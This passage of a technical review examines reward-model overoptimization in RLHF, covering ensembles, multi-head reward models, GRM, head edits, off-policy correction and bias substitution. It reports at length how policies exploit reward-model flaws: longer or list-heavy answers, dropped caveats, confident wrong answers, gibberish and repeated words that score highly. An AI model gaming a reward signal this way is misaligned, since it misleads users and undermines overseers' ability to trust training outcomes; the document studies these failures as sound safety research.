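The policy has three tasks. In TL;DR, it summarizes Reddit posts, and in Helpfulness, it writes an assistant's next reply in a conversation. The reward models for these two tasks learn from human comparisons. In XSum/NLI, the policy writes a short summary of a news article, and the reward model judges whether the article supports the summary. This reward model learns from labels on single examples instead.

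The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training source. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged on responses that one of them had selected. When a model selected the summary it scored highest out of 64, it gave that summary 2.88 on average, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Other models with the same pretraining gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63, which is 89% of the gain over a random summary. Models with different pretraining gave them 2.35, or 76% of the gain.

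The models' choices also depended on pretraining. Two models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for two models from different runs. Models with similar accuracy in distribution thus differed widely in what they would reward under optimization, and much of the difference came from the pretraining seed.

The next table shows how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the best-of-n choice to a response from the starting policy. The ensembles use the mean score, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness.

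| Task | Size of each member | Single model (%) | Finetune ensemble (%) | Pretrain ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| TL;DR | 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR | 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness | 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness | 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness | 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Pretrain ensembles performed best in every row. Finetune ensembles achieved about 40% of that improvement on TL;DR and 52% to 70% of it on Helpfulness. The larger T5 model had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test for the 3B models with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models, but pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles by a statistically significant margin only on TL;DR.

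The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than the choice of members. The mean usually did best or close to it, and the worst case generally did worse. On TL;DR, the 3B pretrain ensemble had a win rate of 90.0% with the mean and 88.3% with the worst case. The conservative rules were slightly ahead only with smaller models on TL;DR.

Reinforcement learning pushed the policies much further than best-of-n did, and with it, ensembles delayed overoptimization more than they prevented it. The table shows the reward that the larger T5 model gave on Helpfulness to policies trained against the smallest reward models. A lower KL coefficient means harder optimization.

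| KL coefficient | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The reward still fell with the pretrain ensemble, but later and from a higher peak. With the 3B ensembles, it did not fall at any coefficient tested. PaLM 2's judgments showed more overoptimization than the T5 model's scores, which suggests that the T5 model made some of the same mistakes as the ensembles.

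These findings are less favorable to ensembles than those of Coste and colleagues, probably in part because Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model. Its preferences are consistent and come from a network much like the proxies, while human comparisons can contain biases that every ensemble member learns. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues stopped most PPO runs after 3,000 steps.

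Fine-tune and pretrain ensembles both average out the randomness that a new head introduces during fine-tuning. The extra gain from a pretrain ensemble must therefore come from differences that were already in the backbones. So even if random heads do harm, averaging over them leaves a substantial error that combining backbones from different pretraining runs can reduce.

That remaining error could still include distortion, because the amount of distortion depends on the pretrained features. If another pretraining run had produced the two-axis feature at twice the scale, as (1.2, 1.6), fine-tuning from a head of zero would predict 1.32 on the new axis instead of 0.81. An ensemble of the two models would predict 1.07, which is closer to the true value of 1.6 than the original model's prediction but still too low. Like the earlier extensions, this example is not a published result.

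### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies' responses differed sharply from both the starting policy's responses and the preference data. They found five, using pretrain ensembles of 770-million-parameter models, and averaging over the members prevented none of them:

- On Helpfulness, the share of answers in the form of a list rose to roughly 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
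- On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
- The amount of text that TL;DR summaries copied from the original post also doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter.
- XSum/NLI summaries also left out more of the numbers. A short, vague summary gives the reward model less to find wrong.

The increase in lists is the most puzzling, since the comparisons show no preference for them. It reached about 50% in policies trained against three of the five members and in the policy trained on the ensemble, so an error may remain after averaging even if not every member shares it.

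Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members extrapolate in the same way. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses in the training data, but they underestimate it far from that data. Suppose five members add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence (invented values). For x extra sentences, the mean is x and the variance is 0.02x². A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives a reward of x − 0.01x², which rises until the response is 50 sentences longer, because up to that point the members' shared preference for length outweighs their growing disagreement. Using the lowest member's score instead gives 0.8x, which rises with every added sentence.

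Combining separate language models as judges can fail in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined verdicts of several evaluator models. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. The policy had learned flawed patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved.

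Pretraining can also cause shared errors. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one from Gemma and one from Llama. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked words.

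Christian and colleagues traced the same difference to the original language models' word probabilities. They also trained their own reward models from both base models, with identical data and settings, and found that the difference persisted.

The members of an ensemble built entirely on Llama would share the Llama bias, so their disagreement would not reveal it. Adding Gemma models would expose part of the bias as disagreement. The finding also complicates the case for protecting pretrained features, because a method that preserves useful features may also preserve biases like these.

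*RewardBench 2* (2025) identifies another bias that comes from the backbone. Reward models rank text from their own base model higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for training data. If this bias were uniform, it would cancel out when all the candidate responses come from one policy, but it could change which response ranks higher when they come from different models.

### Several heads on one backbone

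Training and running five complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so some developers share the backbone and duplicate only the head. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) attached three linear heads to one backbone with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned the backbone and heads together, and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They compared this with an ordinary ensemble of three separate reward models. A model with 6.7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward.

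PPO overoptimized the single reward model, and gold reward declined. The three-headed model avoided most of that decline and reached a gold reward similar to the full ensemble's, while using much less memory. It also needed only one pass over the training data, compared with three for each member of the full ensemble. These results are averages over three runs.

It isn't obvious why three heads on shared features should help at all. Heads i and j disagree about a pair of responses by

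(η_i − η_j) · (φ_c − φ_r),

where φ_c and φ_r are the hidden states of the two responses. If the backbone has lost the information that distinguishes the responses, φ_c − φ_r is close to zero and every head gives both nearly the same score.

The training loss also makes the heads more alike. For fixed features, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the weights of a linear head, so it has no separate local minima where different heads could end up. With noisy labels and enough training, all the heads therefore reach the same weights along every feature direction in which the training pairs differ. They keep their random starting values only along directions in which the pairs never differ.

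The surviving disagreement is thus a sign of unfamiliar features, which is useful for a conservative rule. But it comes from random starting weights, not from different ideas of what makes a response good. In Ahmed and colleagues' model the features change as well, and any distortion that results affects all three heads. (This argument about the heads is an extension of standard results on logistic regression, not a finding from their paper.)

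Three heads and three full models may have given similar results partly because the full models lacked diversity, since they also came from a single pretrained model. Ensemble size may have mattered too. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no gain from using more, but Coste and colleagues reported a noticeable improvement from three to four.

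Earlier evidence gives reason for caution about ensembles that share a backbone. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which ensembles of heads on one backbone had better-calibrated probabilities, but their uncertainty was only weakly related to their errors. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA models worked better against reward hacking (the exploitation of a reward model's errors) than ensembles of linear heads. Each LoRA member can change its own features, so the members can differ more.

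A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. The model in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts several points of a reward distribution, uses the median as the score, and treats the width of the predicted range as uncertainty. The method has a guarantee on how often the range contains the reward. Such guarantees normally assume that new responses resemble the calibration data, and optimizing a policy tends to break that assumption.

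*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of small heads on a frozen backbone, an ensemble of LoRA models, random dropout, and a single linear head with a probability distribution over its weights. Models scored better if they were confident about pairs they ranked correctly and unsure about pairs they ranked wrongly. No method was best in every case, and the size and initialization of the backbone mattered most.

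Starting from an ordinary Qwen3 model, the two methods that froze the backbone did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which could adapt the features. The frozen methods improved considerably when they started from Qwen3 models that another team had fine-tuned on about 26 million preference comparisons. The test measured accuracy and confidence on RewardBench and did not involve optimizing a policy. Still, even if the earlier fine-tuning distorted the features, it also made them more useful for judging responses.

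## Does a reward model with better-preserved features resist overoptimization?

Yang and colleagues optimized policies against their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which keeps training its language-model head on text while it learns to score. GRM resisted overoptimization better than ordinary reward models and ensembles did. But this result comes from one policy and one gold model, and it doesn't show that preserved features were the reason. In a 2026 test, a released GRM also usually gave higher scores to legal answers that lacked necessary caveats, which is a serious flaw.

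### Why test accuracy isn't enough

As the WARM results suggested, a policy can exploit rare, large errors that barely affect a reward model's accuracy. Suppose a reward model ranks most responses correctly but gives an enormous score to one bad response in every thousand. About 0.2% of test pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. In best-of-n sampling with n = 405, about a third of prompts produce at least one such response, which is then always selected. Reinforcement learning can do more harm, because it makes these responses more common once the policy has sampled them.

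Real reward models have errors this extreme. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues found that a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2 can score meaningless text above good reference answers.

### GRM under optimization

Yang and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design. Their gold model was a seven-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They used it to relabel 20,000 comparisons from that collection, then trained proxy reward models on the new labels, starting from Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. The policy was always Gemma 2B, and the test used 1,000 held-out prompts from the same collection.

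The best-of-n sampling experiments went up to n = 405, a KL divergence of 5. Past a divergence of 4, the gold scores of some baselines levelled off or fell while their proxy scores kept rising. GRM's gold score rose throughout and, with Mistral proxies, reached about 1.5, compared with about 0.5 for the ordinary model. All the curves start at zero, so these figures are gains over a single random response. Ensembles of three reward models also helped, as did requiring a larger score gap for clearer preferences, but neither matched GRM.

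PPO was a harder test because Yang and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero. The baselines' gold scores began to fall early in training, while GRM's rose along with its proxy score. The researchers then repeated the experiments with 25% of the training labels flipped at random. Most reward models were overoptimized more severely, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't drop much afterward.

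Finally, GPT-4o compared responses from policies trained against GRM with responses from policies trained against ordinary reward models, using 100 prompts.

| Backbone of both reward models | GRM's policy wins (%) | Tie (%) | Ordinary model's policy wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 68 | 5 | 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 73 | 6 | 21 |

A hundred prompts are enough to show which policy was better. Without ties, the Gemma result is 68 wins out of 95, about four standard errors above an even split. But a hundred prompts are too few to show whether GRM helps more with Mistral than with Gemma, since the five-point difference between the rows is smaller than its standard error of about 6.5 points. These calculations don't include the variation between training runs, which Yang and colleagues don't report.

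Label smoothing shows that test accuracy can be misleading. With Mistral and 40,000 pairs, it raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 68.2% to 72.1%. But in the optimization experiments, which used different training labels, it did worse than the other baselines. Its gold score fell quickly under both best-of-n and PPO while its proxy score rose.

When asked how to get a kite into the air, the policy trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of three reward models wrote a few garbled words and then repeated the same two words over and over. It did much the same on a trivia question about the Eagles. The policy trained on the average score gave sensible advice about the kite. If the repeated words earned a high reward, all three reward models must have overrated them, because a low score from any one of them would have lowered the reward. These examples show that using the lowest score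 can fail completely, but not that it usually does, since Coste and colleagues had found that it reduced overoptimization even without a KL penalty.

### What could explain GRM's advantage?

The gold model and the 7B proxies both start from Mistral 7B Instruct. A method that keeps a proxy close to its original features also keeps it close to the gold model's starting point, so some of the proxy's agreement with the gold model could come from shared quirks. This might be why GRM's advantage in gold score was larger with Mistral than with Gemma. Shared quirks can't be the whole explanation, because GRM also helped with Gemma, and GPT-4o, a more independent judge, preferred GRM's policies in both cases.

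Training without a KL penalty favors robust reward models. GPT-4o judged the policies after PPO training, when the ordinary models' gold scores had begun to fall. A developer who used a penalty or stopped earlier would probably have seen a smaller gap between robust and ordinary reward models. The prompts also came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiments tested unfamiliar responses but not unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

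It is also unclear which part of GRM was responsible. Yang and colleagues varied the weight of the text loss only in their accuracy tests, so the optimization results don't separate its effect from that of GRM's nonlinear head. These results also don't show whether the text loss preserved old features or taught the backbone new ones.

### A blind spot in a GRM model

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests a released GRM model with three billion parameters and seven other open reward models. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of responses, one sound and one with a specific flaw. In 784 of the pairs, the responses answer questions on law, policy and compliance. Attorneys wrote or revised the sound answers to these questions, and a language model rewrote each one to introduce the flaw at nearly the same length. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark of general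 instructions.

GRM ranked 74.2% of the test pairs correctly, the fourth-best result of the eight models. It got every pair right when the flawed answer put the burden of proof on the wrong party. But when the flawed answer dropped words such as "likely" and "generally" and presented its conclusions as certain, GRM preferred the sound answer in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.4%), the lowest score of any model on any type of flaw. A policy trained against GRM could raise its reward by stating uncertain conclusions as facts.

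Liu and colleagues had no ordinary model trained on the same data for comparison, so the failure doesn't show that the text loss caused harm. The checkpoint is also a later release than the models in Yang and colleagues' paper, and Liu and colleagues don't describe its training. But a limit in the base model can't easily explain the failure, because a reward model from another developer, Skywork, also starts from the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and ranked 75.7% of the same pairs correctly.

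### Is the fault in the head or the features?

Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the reward models by changing only the head. For each type of flaw they targeted, they took the training pairs that the model ranked wrongly, subtracted the sound answer's hidden state from the flawed answer's, and averaged the differences. This gave one direction per type. Let w be the weights of the reward head and P the projection onto the space that these directions span. The new head is

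w_new = w − αPw.

With α = 1, differences between responses along those directions no longer affect the reward. A larger α reverses their original effect, because the edit multiplies the part of the head in that space by 1 − α. For GRM, Liu and colleagues chose α = 1.25, so the edited head mildly penalizes what the original head rewarded. For another model, RM-Mistral, they chose α = 2.5, which makes the penalty 1.5 times as large as the original reward.

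GRM misranked all 20 training pairs with missing caveats. The cosine between its head and the direction for this flaw was 0.33. In a hidden state with 3,072 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the head strongly rewarded missing caveats.

The table compares the edited GRM with the original and with a version that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on a mix of the same training pairs and general preference data. The last three rows use the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the worse response is more detailed.

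| Test | Original (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Edited head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four targeted types of flaw | 46.5 | 54.3 | 82.9 |
| Other nine types | 84.8 | 86.3 | 84.4 |
| RM-Bench, all subjects | 53.0 | 53.2 | 56.6 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 31.8 | 32.8 | 64.3 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 36.2 | 36.2 | 28.9 |

Liu and colleagues don't report the edited GRM's accuracy on missing caveats separately, but their published figures imply it was at least 69%. The model ranked 188 of the 210 pairs (89.5%) in the broader sycophancy category correctly. Even if it ranked all 140 pairs with the other two flaws correctly, it must also have been right on at least 48 of the 70 pairs with missing caveats.

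The edit raised all eight reward models' accuracy on the targeted flaws by 15 to 36 points. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy on the other flaws also rose for every model, but their table shows small declines for three, including GRM.

The backbone didn't change, so GRM's hidden states must already have contained much of the information needed to tell these sound answers from flawed ones, but the head had weighted it wrongly. This is evidence that fine-tuning hadn't erased the relevant features, at least for these flaws.

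If changing only the head corrects a reward model's error, that isn't evidence against feature distortion in the broader sense, which includes a head that fits the features for familiar text but not for other text. In the two-axis example, the backbone computes a single number, so no new head can restore the correct balance between the axes. But a real hidden state has thousands of entries and may keep the two kinds of information separate even after their relative sizes have changed, in which case a new head could correct the error. The same change would also work if the features were not distorted and the head had learned from annotators who liked confident answers.

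The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker evidence about the head than it seems. Liu and colleagues froze the head during fine-tuning and trained the backbone on only 942 pairs at a low learning rate. They also didn't refit the head by ordinary training on the same pairs, which would have shown whether their formula has any advantage over a standard linear probe.

The results on RM-Bench are not fully independent either, because Liu and colleagues took RM-Bench performance into account when they chose α. But choosing one number can hardly explain why GRM's accuracy on chat doubled. Its accuracy on code also rose, from 26.2% to 47.1%. The decline in mathematics suggests some of the removed directions were useful there.

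### When the policy causes the shift

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives an explanation of overoptimization that doesn't depend on damaged features. Developers often train the reward model on pairs of responses from the starting policy, π₁. Reinforcement learning then changes π₁ into a new policy, πᵢ, which writes different responses. If the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for π₁'s responses usually isn't the best fit for πᵢ's. Even unlimited comparisons of π₁'s responses would not remove this problem.

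Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, but to give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The correct weight for a pair is

w = [πᵢ(y_c | x) · πᵢ(y_r | x)] / [π₁(y_c | x) · π₁(y_r | x)].

These weights can become extreme. If every token in two 50-token responses is 1.1 times as likely under πᵢ as under π₁, the pair's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few such pairs would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to a small power, 0.001 in their language-model experiments, and limit them further. This makes the weights almost equal, so even a pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely has a weight of about 0.9.

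The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. With a one-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and three rounds of the method raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. In a separate run with GPT-4.1 nano supplying the labels and judging the results, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four points.

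Much of the improvement probably came from moving the reference point of the KL penalty. After each round, Ackermann and colleagues also reset it from the starting policy to the latest one, which lets the policy move farther from where it started. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore required no correction to the reward model. The original reward model must still have given useful guidance farther from the starting policy than the fixed penalty allowed. Weakening the fixed penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

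The remaining four points may come from the weights or from retraining itself, since the comparison doesn't include a reward model retrained with equal weights. Because the weights are so close to equal, the experiments are weak evidence that mismatched training data caused the overoptimization, even though the theoretical argument is sound.

Policy-induced shift and feature distortion can also occur together. The shift determines which responses the reward model has to score, and distortion could make those scores worse. Reweighting old comparisons can't correct every error of this kind. In the two-axis example, no training pair varies along the new axis, so reweighting the pairs gives the model no information about it. Better-preserved features or new comparisons of the current policy's responses could help in that case.

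### When removing one bias strengthens another

A repair like Liu and colleagues' head edit may also change what a policy learns to exploit. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The highest penalty was 8 points of reward per 100 tokens.

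The penalty shortened responses from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Lamparth and colleagues saw none of this when they ran the same training without the penalty, using four runs per setting. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

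Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. They argue that features such as length and confidence are correlated, so when a developer removes the reward for one, the policy exploits another. Accuracy could also have fallen simply because the penalty removed some tokens that had helped the model reach correct answers.

They also prove that no score from a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful repair from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the test uses the true reward. This is because the outcome depends on the starting policy, which the test set leaves out.

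Suppose a repaired reward model scores vague answers 0, careful answers 1 and confident wrong answers 2. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy again weights each answer's starting probability by e raised to its score.

| Starting policy | Careful answers, before → after | Confident wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely writes confident wrong answers | 50% → 73% | 0.1% → 0.4% |
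| Often writes confident wrong answers | 40% → 37% | 20% → 50% |

The reward model and all its test scores are the same in both rows, but it improves the first policy and ruins the second.

The theorem means only that test scores can't guarantee a good outcome, so they may still be useful in most cases. But Lamparth and colleagues also found failures in practice. They applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models, which cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. When they used the corrected models for best-of-n, one chose correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems 3.6 percentage points less often. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out bias substitution.

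Liu and colleagues' edit removes several directions at once, so it could have similar effects. They didn't optimize a policy against the edited reward models, which they list as a limitation. GRM doesn't target a specific bias, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but a policy could still exploit any errors that remain in its scores.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict policy quality?

Lamparth and colleagues cite several studies in which a reward model's benchmark score did not predict the quality of the policy trained with it. In a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy under PPO. Two other studies found that scores on fixed tests did not predict policy quality, even when training started from the same policy. These cases show that a developer can't choose a reward model by its benchmark rank alone, but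 they don't establish how strongly benchmark scores and policy quality are related on average.

The base model seems to matter too. According to Lamparth and colleagues, RewardBench 2 observed that a reward model's high score may not carry over to PPO when the policy comes from a different model family. One possible reason is that a policy from the same family writes text that the reward model's pretrained features represent well. But a policy and reward model that share a base model may also share blind spots.

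Yang and colleagues covered both situations by training a Gemma policy against Gemma and Mistral reward models. GRM beat the ordinary reward model in both, so its advantage didn't depend on a shared base model. But the Gemma and Mistral reward models also differed in size, so the results can't show whether sharing a base model is better.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any repaired reward model by optimizing at least two starting policies from different families against it. They also want developers to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, and a measure of correctness. Yang and colleagues partly met this standard when they tested GRM. They optimized a policy against the reward model and measured the results with a gold model and GPT-4o, but they used only one starting policy and didn't report whether its answers became longer, more confident or more sycophantic.
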